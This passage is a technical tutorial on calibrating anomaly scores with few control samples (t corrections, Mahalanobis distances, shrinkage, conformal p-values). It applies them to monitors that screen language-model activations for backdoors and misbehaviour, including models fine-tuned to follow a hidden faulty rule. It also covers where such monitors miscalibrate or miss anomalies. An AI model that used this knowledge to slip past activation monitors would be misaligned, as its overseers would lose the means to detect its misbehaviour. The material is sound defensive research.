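The opposite error arises when an analyst computes the mean and standard deviation from a batch that includes the test item. An extreme item then inflates the standard deviation used to judge it. Suppose a pool of N scores contains N − 1 zeros and one anomaly of size Ny. The mean is y and the standard deviation is y√N, so the anomaly's z-score is

z = (Ny − y) / (y√N) = (N − 1)/√N

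however large y is. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, use this example to explain a result that Shiffler published in 1988: no z-score in a pool of N can exceed (N − 1)/√N. The limit is 2.85 for ten points and 3.02 for 11. A 3-sigma rule therefore never fires in a pool of ten or fewer, and a 4-sigma rule needs at least 18. Iglewicz and Hoaglin illustrate this with ten numbers, eight of them between 2.1 and 2.6 and the other two 8.2 and 8.3. The highest z-score is 1.91.

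An analyst can run into this limit without recognising it. In *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, Chamness and Traylor (2016) studied how busy disk drives were in more than 45,000 groups of 14 drives. They standardised each drive against its own group and found that the z-scores stopped abruptly at 3.474. The team that had supplied the data attributed this to physical constraints, but 3.474 is 13/√14, the largest z-score possible in a group of 14.

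Several anomalies in one pool hide each other. Chamness and Traylor prove that if k of the N points are outliers, their z-scores can't exceed

√((N − 1)(N − k) / (Nk))

In a group of 14, the highest possible z-score is 2.36 for two outliers and 1.85 for three. A batch of prompts containing three copies of the same attack would have the same problem. For five outliers to reach a z-score of 4, the pool needs at least 86 points. The paper's worked example gives 55, but its formula limits z-scores in a pool of that size to 3.13.

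In the running example, pooling the test prompt with the five controls gives a mean of 1.09, a standard deviation of 0.265 and a z-score of 1.73, close to the limit of 2.04 for six points. This score contains the same information as before, on a different scale. If z_p is the pooled z-score of an item that the analyst picked out in advance, then

t = z_p √(N(N − 2)) / √((N − 1)² − N z_p²)

has a t distribution with N − 2 degrees of freedom. Putting in N = 6 and z_p = 1.73 gives t = 3.18 again. NIST, the US standards institute, gives cutoffs built on the same relation for a test that looks for several outliers in a pool. That test also has to allow for picking the most extreme point after seeing the data.

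Thresholds have a similar problem if the analyst sets them by scoring the controls against their own mean and standard deviation, because this makes the controls look too normal. The detector in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) combines scores from every layer and uses 200 clean examples for calibration. To set its threshold, it leaves out each example in turn, re-estimates how the layers vary together from the other 199, and scores the one left out. Scoring controls against statistics that include them would hardly matter for a single score with 200 controls, but with five controls it means that none can score above 1.79.

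### Scores that are not normal

The t correction accounts for estimation error but still assumes a normal null distribution. The next table shows how often a non-anomalous item exceeds each cutoff when the analyst knows the mean and standard deviation exactly, so there is no estimation error. The Laplace distribution is symmetric with heavy tails, and the exponential distribution has a long tail on the right only.

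| Shape of the null distribution | z > 1.645 | z > 3 | z > 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5% | 0.135% | 0.0032% |
| Laplace | 4.9% | 0.72% | 0.17% |
| Exponential | 7.1% | 1.8% | 0.67% |

Heavy tails barely change the false positive rate at the 5% level, but they multiply it by five at 3 sigma. A long right tail raises it at every threshold. These figures assume that the mean and standard deviation are known exactly, so more controls can't lower them if the analyst still uses a normal or t table.

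Small control sets make the problem worse. With five controls drawn from an exponential distribution, a t-test at a nominal 5% level has a false-positive rate of about 10%. Under the same assumption, the running example's p-value of 0.017 would be about 0.06 after correction. If the long tail were on the left, the test would instead give too few false positives for high scores.

Simulations in neuropsychology show the same pattern. Crawford, Garthwaite and colleagues (2006), in *Testing for a deficit in single-case studies*, found that heavy tails alone raised the t-test's false-positive rate only modestly with small control groups, and that the rate fell below the nominal 5% with larger ones. Skew and heavy tails together raised the rate much more, to as high as 9.96% for the t-test and 14.31% for the uncorrected z-score. Because the simulations tested a 5% level, they provide little evidence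 about thresholds of 3 or 4 sigma, where the shape of the tail matters more.

Evidence on the shape of activations is mixed, and most of it concerns the thousands of numbers inside one activation vector, whereas screening depends on how one projection varies from prompt to prompt. According to *Expected Attention* (2025), the vectors entering a model's main components look roughly normal apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers, while earlier work found Laplace-like shapes inside those components. *RDQ* (2026) reports that 27 of the 32 layers of LLaMA-3-8B fail a normality test, although it lists six layers as passing rather than five. The distribution in one of the failing layers has two separate peaks. A failed test doesn't show how far a distribution is from normal, because with enough data even a trivial difference causes a failure.

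*Sliding Networks* (2026) reports the skewness and excess kurtosis of activation values in a small experimental model. Skewness is 0 for a symmetric distribution and 2 for an exponential one. Excess kurtosis measures tail weight and is 0 for the normal distribution, 3 for the Laplace and 6 for the exponential. Inside the first block, the values had skewness between 3.4 and 7.5 and excess kurtosis between 29 and 79. After that block, the residual stream, which is the running total to which every block adds its output, had skewness of 0.04 and excess kurtosis of −0.12. In a model like this, an analyst who screens the residual stream starts with values much closer to a normal distribution than one who screens the inside of a block.

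Projection should usually help too, because it adds up many coordinates, and sums of many comparable terms tend towards a normal distribution. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) similarly argues that when a model's layers mix many coordinates, excess kurtosis falls, while adding the old activation back in preserves it.

The argument fails if a few coordinates dominate the sum. Some models have "massive activations", coordinates far larger than the rest. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports the cosine similarity between pairs of random directions drawn with the same covariance as each model's activations, which would be near 0 if thousands of coordinates contributed equally. The 95th percentile was 0.26 for OLMo-3, 0.90 for a Llama model and 0.995 for a Qwen model, so many of the random directions in Qwen were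 nearly identical. The distribution of scores there could depend on a handful of coordinates. If one of those is large on some prompts and small on others, the scores will fall into two clusters. The paper's main fix is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation in a separate sample with matching format and token positions, leaving out the tokens where massive activations occur.

Five controls are too few to show the shape of the score distribution. Even a strongly skewed distribution often yields five unremarkable numbers, so passing a normality test at n = 5 is almost no evidence of normality. The analyst can instead run a few hundred ordinary prompts through the model, project their activations at the same layer and plot a histogram. These prompts may be too unlike the test prompt to use for estimating the mean, but they can show whether the scores are badly skewed.

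### Transformations, medians and shared variances

If a larger sample shows skew, the analyst can transform the scores before computing t. Taking logarithms turns a lognormal distribution, a common skewed shape, into a normal one. Iglewicz and Hoaglin warn that treating lognormal data as normal typically makes some ordinary points look like outliers. In the running example, taking logs raises the p-value from 0.017 to 0.031.

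Projections have no natural zero and can be negative, so the analyst may have to add a constant before taking logs, and the result depends on that constant. In the running example, adding 1 to every score before taking logs gives a p-value of 0.024. The five controls fit all three versions equally well, so the analyst should use other data to choose the transformation before seeing the test score.

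A second option replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the controls from their own median. Iglewicz and Hoaglin's modified z-score is

M = 0.6745 (x − median) / MAD

where 0.6745 puts M on the scale of an ordinary z-score for large normal samples. They suggest flagging values beyond 3.5 in either direction. In the running example, the median is 1.0 and the MAD is 0.1, so M = 3.71. Replacing the highest control with a contaminated one that scores 1.6, which cut the ordinary z-score to 1.51, leaves M at 3.71.

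This protects against a bad control but doesn't correct for a small sample. For normal scores, the MAD needs about 2.7 times as many controls as the standard deviation to reach the same precision. The t table doesn't apply to M, so the cutoff has to come from simulation. In Iglewicz and Hoaglin's simulations of normal data, the cutoff for a 5% error rate was 4.19 with ten observations, 3.78 with 20 and 3.60 with 40. They scored each observation against a pool that included it. The 5% also seems to be the chance of flagging at least one observation in the pool, since far fewer than 5% of normal observations would lie beyond 3.6. The cutoffs therefore don't carry over directly to one test item scored against separate controls.

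Using the median doesn't correct for skew either, because the MAD measures spread in the middle of the distribution and false positives come from the tail. Piovesana (2014) compared ordinary z-scores, Crawford and Howell's method and a median-based z-score on seven psychological tests with different amounts of skew. With adequate sample sizes, the ordinary z-score produced the fewest errors, though it still misclassified many cases when the distribution had a long right tail.

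The third option is to borrow information about the variance from other scores. Geneticists often measure thousands of genes in a few samples, so each gene has a poor variance estimate but there are thousands of them. Gordon Smyth's moderated t-statistic, from 2004, pulls each gene's variance towards a typical value:

s̃² = (d₀s₀² + ds²) / (d₀ + d)

Here s² is the gene's own variance with d degrees of freedom, and s₀² is the typical variance. The weight d₀ is larger when the true variances are more alike. Replacing s with s̃ in the t formula gives a statistic with d₀ + d degrees of freedom.

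An analyst could treat concepts at one layer like genes. In the running example, s² = 0.025 and d = 4. Suppose the other concepts at that layer have a typical variance of 0.04 and are similar enough to justify d₀ = 8. Then s̃² = (0.32 + 0.10)/12 = 0.035, and t drops from 3.18 to 2.68. The p-value still falls from 0.017 to 0.010, because there are now 12 degrees of freedom instead of 4. If the typical variance were 0.09, t would be 1.92 and the p-value 0.039.

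The method assumes that the scores are normally distributed and that their true variances cluster around a common value. Variances from different layers, or from concept vectors of different lengths, therefore need rescaling first.

All 640 scores come from the same five controls, so if those five prompts happen to be unusually alike, the variance estimates will be too low for many concepts and layers at once, and averaging over them won't correct it. The estimates will also agree with one another more closely than independent estimates would, which makes the true variances look more alike than they are and pushes d₀ up. Genes measured in the same samples have this problem too, but it is worse here because neighbouring layers often hold nearly the same information. Estimating s₀² and d₀ from several separate sets of normal prompts would be safer, though it assumes that prompts in those sets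 vary about as much as the matched controls do.

Tests that use only the ranks of the scores avoid assumptions about shape altogether, but with five controls they can't produce a small p-value.

### Averages and single items

An analyst can reduce noise by testing several prompts for the same concept and averaging their scores. An average varies less than a single prompt, so the denominator has to change. In each row below, s is the standard deviation of the n control values, which are independent of one another:

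| Test item | Each control | Denominator of t |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | One prompt | s√(1 + 1/n) |
| Average of m independent prompts | One prompt | s√(1/m + 1/n) |
| Average of m prompts with correlation r | One prompt | s√((1 + (m − 1)r)/m + 1/n) |
| Average of m prompts | Average of m prompts, built the same way | s√(1 + 1/n) |

Using the first denominator for an average of independent prompts makes the test too cautious. If the 1.55 in the running example were the average of three independent prompts, the second denominator would give t = 4.76 and a p-value of 0.0044. As m grows, the second denominator shrinks towards s/√n, the denominator of the one-sample t-test, which is correct when the test value has no sampling error. Even then, the p-value would fall only to 0.0007, because five controls still limit how well the analyst can estimate the normal mean and spread.

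The more dangerous mistake is treating related prompts as independent. Suppose ten test prompts come from one template, with a correlation of 0.5, and their average is 1.5 control standard deviations above the mean of five controls. The formula for independent prompts gives t = 2.74 and a p-value of 0.026. Allowing for the correlation gives t = 1.73 and a p-value of 0.079. The safest design is in the last row of the table, where each control is an average over the same number of prompts from its own template. The control standard deviation then already includes the effect of shared wording, so the analyst doesn't need to know the correlation. However, ten prompts per template yield only one control.

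The same issue arises within a single prompt when its score is an average over tokens. *SLAM* (Harel-Canada and Sahai, 2026) watermarks a language model's text by shifting the model's activations along directions that represent grammatical structure. To detect the watermark, it averages the projection onto each direction across the text's T tokens and divides by σ/√T, where σ is the standard deviation, as if the tokens were independent. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so this can overstate the z-score. If 200 tokens carry only as much information as 50 independent ones, the z-score is twice as large as it should be.

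Harel-Canada and Sahai correct for this by standardising the combined score again, using its mean and standard deviation across 100 unmarked texts. This compares whole texts with whole texts, so an error in scale cancels out if the texts have similar lengths. They flag scores of 2 or more and estimate a false-positive rate of about 2.3% by fitting a normal distribution. Allowing for error in the estimated mean and standard deviation raises this only to 2.5%, because 100 controls are enough at this cutoff. The shape of the distribution could matter more. The combined score leaves out every direction with a z-score below 0.5, which may give it a long right tail. If the distribution were exponential, a cutoff of 2 would flag 5% of unmarked texts.

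## Distance scores with more dimensions than controls

The t correction applies to one number per item, such as a projection onto a concept direction. A distance score uses the whole activation vector. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance D:

D² = (x − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x̄)

Here x is the new activation and x̄ is the mean of the controls. S is their sample covariance matrix, a d × d table of how much each coordinate varies and how each pair varies together. With one coordinate, D is the absolute value of the z-score. With several, D gives more weight to directions in which the controls vary little. Suppose two coordinates each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because when one coordinate is high, the other is rarely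 low.

The Mahalanobis distance suits activations, whose coordinates are often correlated, and it requires only normal examples. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested it on kinds of misbehaviour that were missing from the training data. A classifier trained to recognise unsafe conversations caught 38.8% of these cases on average, at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised this to 44.8%.

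The distance also rises for harmless inputs that are unfamiliar. The combined monitor flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. When Feng and colleagues added 20 Swahili conversations to the data that defined normal, the rate fell to 7.6% and average detection stayed at 44.8%. Those 20 examples added variance in the directions where Swahili differs, but the rest of the covariance matrix came from a much larger training set. An analyst with only 20 controls in total has to estimate the whole matrix from them.

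### Too few controls to invert the matrix

Subtracting the mean from n controls leaves vectors that span at most n − 1 directions. With 20 controls and the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, S therefore gives zero variance in at least 4,077 directions, so S⁻¹ does not exist.

A common workaround is the pseudoinverse, which inverts S in the directions where the controls vary and ignores the others. Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, prove that every control is then exactly (n − 1)/√n from the mean, whatever the data. With 20 controls, every distance is 4.25, so the distances contain no information about what is normal. A new normal item can even have a smaller distance than any control. If activations varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions, its distance would be about 0.3, because nearly all of its deviation would lie in the ignored directions, where most of an anomaly's deviation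 could lie too.

Pires and Branco also tested five outlier detectors recommended for high-dimensional data. They simulated groups of 40 normal observations with 2,000 variables and set each detector to flag 2.5% of normal observations, or one in 40. The detectors flagged medians of 2, 2, 4, 12 and 17 observations per group. With five variables, four of the five detectors came closer to the intended rate.

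### Inflation with 20 dimensions and 50 controls

The distance can mislead even when S has an inverse. An analyst might have 50 controls in 20 dimensions. If the analyst knew the true mean and covariance matrix Σ, D² for a normal item would average 20, because it would follow a chi-squared distribution with 20 degrees of freedom, as *Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019) explains for normally distributed data.

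The controls average slightly less from their own mean. Write uᵢ for control i minus x̄. The squared distances add up to

Σᵢ uᵢᵀS⁻¹uᵢ = trace(S⁻¹ Σᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ) = trace(S⁻¹ (n − 1)S) = (n − 1)d

where Σᵢ means a sum over the controls. The average is (n − 1)d/n = 49 × 20/50 = 19.6, for any data.

For a new normal item, x − x̄ has covariance (1 + 1/n)Σ, for the same reason as in the single-score case. If the data are normally distributed, S is independent of x̄, a fact that *Focused median bias reduction* (2026) uses for the distance between two groups. The average of S⁻¹ is larger than Σ⁻¹ by a factor of (n − 1)/(n − d − 2). Multiplying the two factors by d gives

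average D² = (1 + 1/n) × (n − 1)/(n − d − 2) × d = 1.02 × 49/28 × 20 = 35.7

So a new normal item has almost twice the average squared distance of the controls. By chance, S underestimates the variance in some directions, and inverting S turns those underestimates into large distances. The next table shows how this depends on n when d = 20. The last column uses a cutoff of 31.4, which would flag 5% of normal items if the analyst knew the true mean and covariance.

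| Controls (n) | Average D², controls | Average D², new normal items | New normal items above 31.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19.3 | 74.9 | 90% |
| 50 | 19.6 | 35.7 | 55% |
| 100 | 19.8 | 25.6 | 23% |
| 200 | 19.9 | 22.5 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 6% |

For normal data with n > d, an exact correction exists. The quantity

F = D² (n − d) / (d(n − 1)(1 + 1/n))

has an F distribution with d and n − d degrees of freedom. With d = 1, this is the square of the corrected t-score. With 50 controls and 20 dimensions, the right 5% cutoff is about 64. The analyst could not find it by looking at the controls' distances from their own mean, because none of those can exceed (n − 1)²/n = 48.

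### Held-out and cross-fitted distances

A more general fix is to score each control as if it were new. The analyst can estimate x̄ and S from half of the controls and score the other half, or leave out one control at a time and score it against the rest. In the example, leaving one out raises the controls' average squared distance from 19.6 to 36.3. This is slightly higher than the new item's 35.7 because each control is scored against 49 others instead of 50.

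Holding out controls makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't make S more accurate. With 20 controls, a half split leaves ten for estimating S, so the average squared distance is finite only up to seven dimensions. Leaving out one control at a time raises that limit to 16, though the distances are already very unstable by then. The threshold also has to be set from only 10 held-out distances with a half split, or 20 with leave-one-out.

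Leave-one-out scoring should leave the control out of every step that uses the controls. In tests on models with hidden backdoors, the detector in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* was meant to raise false alarms on 10% of clean inputs, but the average rate was 12.5% to 15.7%, depending on the model. The paper attributes the excess to sampling error with 200 controls. But sampling error should push some rates below 10%, and the average rates for the other two types of attack in the paper were also above 10%. Another possible cause is that the method leaves each control out only at the last step, when it combines the layers. By then, the control has already influenced the mean and standard deviation of every coordinate, which makes its own scores slightly too low.

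Cross-fitting removes a related bias when the test item is a group of prompts. The separation s between two groups satisfies s² = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the difference between their true means. The naive estimate uses the same estimated difference twice, so its errors are squared and can't cancel. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, avoid this by splitting the data into halves A and B and computing

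Δ̂_Aᵀ Σ̂_A⁻¹ Δ̂_B

where the hats mark estimates. The errors in Δ̂_A and Δ̂_B are independent, so their product averages out instead of adding a bias proportional to d/n. They average the result over four random splits. In a simulation with 768 dimensions, 300 data points and no true separation, the naive estimate of s was 3.24 and the cross-fitted one was 0.50. A rough calculation, which is not theirs, gives nearly the same inflation. If the groups are equal in size, errors in the two means add about 4d/n = 10.2 to s², and the square root of that is 3.2. Brain-imaging researchers use the same idea to compare patterns of brain activity, and *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016) notes that it gives an unbiased estimate of the squared distance.

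Cross-fitting removes the bias, but the estimate is still noisy. Suppose the analyst has 20 concept prompts and 20 controls, and activations vary along 100 directions with equal, known variance. If the two groups didn't really differ, the naive estimate of s would be about 3.2. The cross-fitted estimate of s² from one split would average zero, with a standard deviation of 2, so a true s below about 2 would be hard to distinguish from zero. A single prompt can't be cross-fitted, because one activation can't be split into two independent measurements.

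### Shrinking the covariance

Shrinkage replaces S with a compromise between S and a simpler matrix T:

Σ̂ = (1 − λ)S + λT

T can be the diagonal of S, or the identity matrix multiplied by the average variance. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses λ from the data. If T has positive variance in every direction, Σ̂ is invertible even when n is far below d. *Optimal Recovery of Mahalanobis Distance in High Dimension* (2019) warns that the distance can fail completely when data are noisy and n is close to d, and recommends shrinking the estimated variances along the main directions of variation.

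With 20 controls and 4,096 dimensions, S contributes nothing in 4,077 directions, so T alone determines their weights in the distance. If T is a multiple of the identity, the distance weights all those directions as if they varied equally. The F distribution no longer applies, so the analyst needs held-out controls to set a threshold.

The extreme version keeps only the variances. *Classification Using Global and Local Mahalanobis Distances* (2024) proposes using the diagonal of S or the identity matrix when there are more dimensions than observations. *MMDCP* (2025) also uses only the diagonal. The distance then no longer accounts for correlations between coordinates, which is the advantage of the Mahalanobis distance. In the earlier example, (2, 2) and (2, −2) would both have a distance of 2.8.

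The diagonal version still needs held-out controls. With 20 controls, each coordinate contributes 0.95 on average to a control's own squared distance and 1.17 to a new normal item's. Over 4,096 independent coordinates, the totals would be about 3,900 and 4,800, a gap of about eight standard deviations. Real coordinates are correlated, so the gap would be smaller relative to the spread.

### Projecting onto a few components

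The analyst can instead choose k directions and compute the distance using only the projections onto them. The directions could be the principal components, or main directions of variation, of the activations on several hundred other prompts. The next table assumes 20 controls and normally distributed data. The last column shows the distance from the mean, measured with the true covariance, at which an anomaly's average D² reaches the correct cutoff.

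| Components (k) | Average D², controls | Average D², new normal items | 5% cutoff, known covariance | Correct 5% cutoff | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 11.1 | 19.3 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 24.9 | 18.3 | 59 | 3.8 |
| 15 | 14.3 | 99.8 | 25.0 | 276 | 5.3 |

Twenty controls can support two or three components, or perhaps five if the anomaly is large. Guarding against contaminated controls lowers that number. According to *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017), a standard robust estimate of the covariance works best with more than five observations per dimension, so 20 controls allow at most three components.

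The analyst must fix the directions before looking at the controls or the test item. Pires and Branco prove that when d ≥ n − 1, the data can be projected onto two dimensions to match any arrangement of n points that don't all lie on one line, so an analyst who searches for a projection with an outlier will always find one.

The main drawback of scoring activations only along chosen directions is that the score misses anomalies outside them. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) uses only the first principal component of safe prompts and measures how far a new activation's direction deviates from it. *TrajGuard* (2026) combines principal components with shrinkage. Both methods favour high-variance directions, but *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* reports that the clearest anomalies appear in coordinates that vary little on clean inputs.

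### Nearest neighbours and local outliers

A nearest-neighbour score measures the distance to the closest control instead of to the mean. One reason to prefer it is that, in many dimensions, normal data lie near the surface of a sphere and almost never near its centre, so closeness to the mean describes normality poorly (*Infinite-dimensional Mahalanobis Distance with Applications to Kernelized Novelty Detection*, 2024). The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how sparse the controls are around the new item with how sparse they are around its neighbours, so it can handle controls that form several clusters of different density.

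With ordinary distances, neither score needs a covariance matrix. Each control's nearest neighbour is one of 19 others and the test item's is one of 20, so the comparison is nearly fair without correction. But 20 points barely cover a high-dimensional space. If 4,096 coordinates varied independently and equally, the nearest of 20 controls would be only about 2% closer than the average one. LOF would also have to estimate local density from a handful of distances. *DOD* (2025) proposes an outlier score for such data that compares observations by their distances to the others. That score can't recover structure that the 20 controls don't contain.

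### EleutherAI's quirky models

The most direct comparison of these scores on language models is EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025). Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained an "Alice-like" name and to use a faulty rule when it contained a "Bob-like" name. The detector had to recognise when the model used the faulty rule, without having seen labelled examples.

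The trusted data, which defined normal behaviour, consisted of questions from the easiest quarter with four Alice-like names. The untrusted test data came from the hardest quarter and used 12 other names of each kind. An earlier version used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by recognising the name. With more names, detection on Mistral became harder or stayed about the same on every task except modular addition.

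In the online setting, a detector received only trusted data before scoring the test prompts, which corresponds to catching an anomaly the first time it happens. In the offline setting, it also received the unlabelled test prompts. The best offline detector, quantum entropy, rescales the test activations using the trusted covariance, finds the direction in which they vary most, and combines distance along that direction with the Mahalanobis distance. The method requires a batch of test prompts, preferably with many anomalies of the same kind.

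Averaged over tasks, the online AUROCs for Mistral were 0.816 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.846 for LOF, while quantum entropy reached 0.936 offline. For Llama, the AUROCs were 0.741, 0.762 and 0.791 respectively. Results differed greatly between tasks. The next table gives Mistral's AUROCs, averaged over layers. The attribution score applies LOF to estimates of how much each attention head, a component within a layer, affects the model's answer.

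| Task | Mahalanobis | LOF | Attribution + LOF | Quantum entropy (offline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.912 | 0.919 |
| Subtraction | 0.899 | 0.889 | 0.853 | 0.915 |
| Multiplication | 0.857 | 0.848 | 0.818 | 0.883 |
| City populations | 0.867 | 0.864 | 0.776 | 0.875 |
| Hemispheres | 0.812 | 0.732 | 0.789 | 0.892 |
| Sentiment | 0.597 | 0.619 | 0.480 | 0.746 |
| Natural-language inference | 0.549 | 0.522 | 0.825 | 0.630 |
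| Science questions | 0.464 | 0.547 | 0.575 | 0.481 |

Both online activation scores were close to chance on natural-language inference, where the model judges whether one statement follows from another. The Mahalanobis distance reached 0.726 at its best layer, but picking the best of many layers favours scores that are high by chance. The attribution score reached 0.957 when combined across layers, so the model's computations contained a signal that distances between activations largely missed. Llama's scores near 0.5 on this task are weaker evidence against the detectors, because it had not learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name.

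The science questions had a separate problem. The answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones, so even normal test prompts differed greatly from the trusted ones.

Changing the distance score seldom helped with a difficult task. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and LOF were correlated at 0.97. In an earlier write-up of the Mistral experiments, EleutherAI reported that measuring the Mahalanobis distance only along the top principal components lowered the average AUROC from 0.871 to 0.796. Discarding the other directions seems to have removed useful information.

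These AUROCs don't show that the distances were calibrated. If covariance errors inflate the distances of both normal and anomalous test prompts, a threshold set on the trusted prompts could flag most normal test prompts even when the AUROC is high. The change from easy to hard questions makes this more likely. EleutherAI's plots for the city-population task show normal test prompts well separated from trusted ones along the second principal component in the model's middle layer.

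## Rank-based p-values and permutation tests

An analyst can turn any anomaly score, whether a projection or a distance, into a p-value by ranking the test item's score among those of its controls. Unlike the t correction, this method doesn't assume a normal null distribution.

### The conformal p-value

If the test item scores s and the n controls score s₁, …, sₙ, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of controls with sᵢ ≥ s) / (n + 1)

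The name comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach error guarantees to any model's predictions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the p-value tests whether the test item and the controls are exchangeable. If they are, and there are no ties, the test item has probability 1/(n + 1) of taking each of the n + 1 possible ranks. An item ranked k-th from the top gets p = k/(n + 1), so the probability of a p-value that small or smaller is exactly k/(n + 1). Ties can only raise the p-value, because the formula counts a tied control as if it had scored higher.

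In the running example, no control scores as high as the test prompt's 1.55, so p = (1 + 0)/6 = 0.17.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (Barber and Tibshirani, 2025) shows that this is a permutation test for one item against n. The six scores in the example have 6! = 720 possible orders, all equally likely if nothing is unusual. If the last position represents the test item, the permutation p-value is the share of orders in which the last score is at least 1.55. That happens in 5! = 120 orders, so the p-value is 120/720 = 1/6. In general, each item comes last in n! of the (n + 1)! orders, so counting ranks gives the same answer as listing every order.

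Counting ranks requires a scoring rule that treats the test item and the controls alike. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) points out that a rule without this symmetry can still give a valid p-value, but only if the analyst recomputes the score for every arrangement of the data. For the Mahalanobis distance, an easy way to restore the symmetry is to treat each of the n + 1 items in turn as the test item, estimate the mean and covariance from the other n, and rank the resulting distances. Ordinary leave-one-out scoring isn't quite symmetric, because it compares the test item with n controls but each control with only n − 1 others. This difference could matter when there are only five controls.

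### The smallest possible p-value

With n controls, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1). Reaching 0.05 therefore takes at least 19 controls, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. Reaching the one-sided normal p-value for 3 sigma takes 740 controls, and for 4 sigma about 31,600.

The smallest possible p-value doubles to 2/(n + 1) in two common situations. The first is when the analyst would also have flagged an unusually low score, and so should double the p-value. The second is when one contaminated control scores above the test item. In either case, reaching p = 0.05 takes 39 controls instead of 19.

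*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026), a paper on searches for new particles, recommends choosing the size of the control set based on the smallest p-value the analysis needs. In that paper, weighting the controls to resemble the test data more closely raised the smallest attainable p-value by a factor of about 2.4.

A threshold below the floor, the smallest p-value the test can produce, never flags anything. In *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, Thai and Nguyen (2026) looked for manufacturing defects in photographs, using a few pictures of normal products as controls. With four controls, the floor is 0.2, so thresholds of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 produced no false alarms and no detections. Eight controls lowered the floor to 0.111, still above all three thresholds.

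Four controls are enough to use a threshold of 0.20, but that threshold doesn't guarantee a 20% false-alarm rate unless the controls and the normal test pictures are exchangeable. When Thai and Nguyen added noise to the test pictures and kept the four controls clean, the detector flagged 34.1% of normal pictures in one dataset. In another dataset, the same noise hardly changed the scores, and the rate was 13.3%.

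Some methods make fuller use of a small dataset by using the same normal items to build the score and to calibrate it. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes the software package nonconform, covers leave-one-out and bootstrap versions. These give finer p-values, but *Beyond Validity* (2026) warns that they don't automatically keep the exact guarantee. The package also has an option that can produce arbitrarily small p-values, but any such option has to assume something about the null distribution above the highest control score, where there are no data.

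### Valid on average, or for the controls in hand

The guarantee for conformal p-values, like the t-test's false-positive rate, is an average over control sets. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes a researcher who buys one expensive set of clean examples and uses it to screen many future items. The guarantee holds on average across researchers with different control sets, but it may not hold for the one set this researcher has.

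Suppose the analyst has 19 controls and flags every item that scores above all of them, which is the same as flagging p ≤ 0.05. For control i, let uᵢ be the share of normal items that score above it. If the controls are independent and the scores continuous, each uᵢ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The false-positive rate f is the share of normal items above the highest control, so it equals the smallest uᵢ. It exceeds x only if all 19 values exceed x:

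P(f > x) = (1 − x)¹⁹

Across control sets, the false-positive rate follows a Beta(1, 19) distribution, whose mean is 1/20 = 5%. The probability that the rate is at least x is (1 − x)¹⁹, which equals 0.05 when x = 1 − 0.05^(1/19) = 0.146. One control set in twenty therefore has a false-positive rate of 14.6% or more. The median rate is 3.6%, but 38% of control sets have a rate above 5%.

More generally, if the threshold is the ℓ-th highest of n controls, f has a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution. Bates and colleagues credit this result to earlier work. It gives the following rates:

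| Controls | Threshold | Average false-positive rate | Rate that one control set in twenty exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Highest control | 16.7% | 45.1% |
| 19 | Highest control | 5% | 14.6% |
| 99 | Highest control | 1% | 3.0% |
| 99 | Fifth highest | 5% | 9.0% |
| 999 | 50th highest | 5% | 6.2% |

The precision of a tail estimate depends on how many controls lie beyond the threshold. *Beyond Validity* expresses this through nu, the expected number of controls, out of n, in a tail of probability u. The relative error in estimating that tail is about 1/√(nu). A thousand controls provide plenty of information about a 5% tail, which contains about 50 of them. A 0.1% tail contains only about one, so they provide about as much information there as 20 controls would about a 5% tail.

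An analyst who wants 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is at most 5% needs n controls such that 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means at least 59. The same calculation gives 14 controls for a 20% rate and 29 for 10%, which is why Gao's 23 independent units were too few. Thai and Nguyen prove that a broad class of methods that assume nothing about the distribution need at least this many controls. To certify a threshold for new kinds of product, they needed independent kinds, so more pictures of the same products wouldn't have helped. They had only three or four kinds left after other steps, and their procedure returned no usable threshold in any of 960 configurations.

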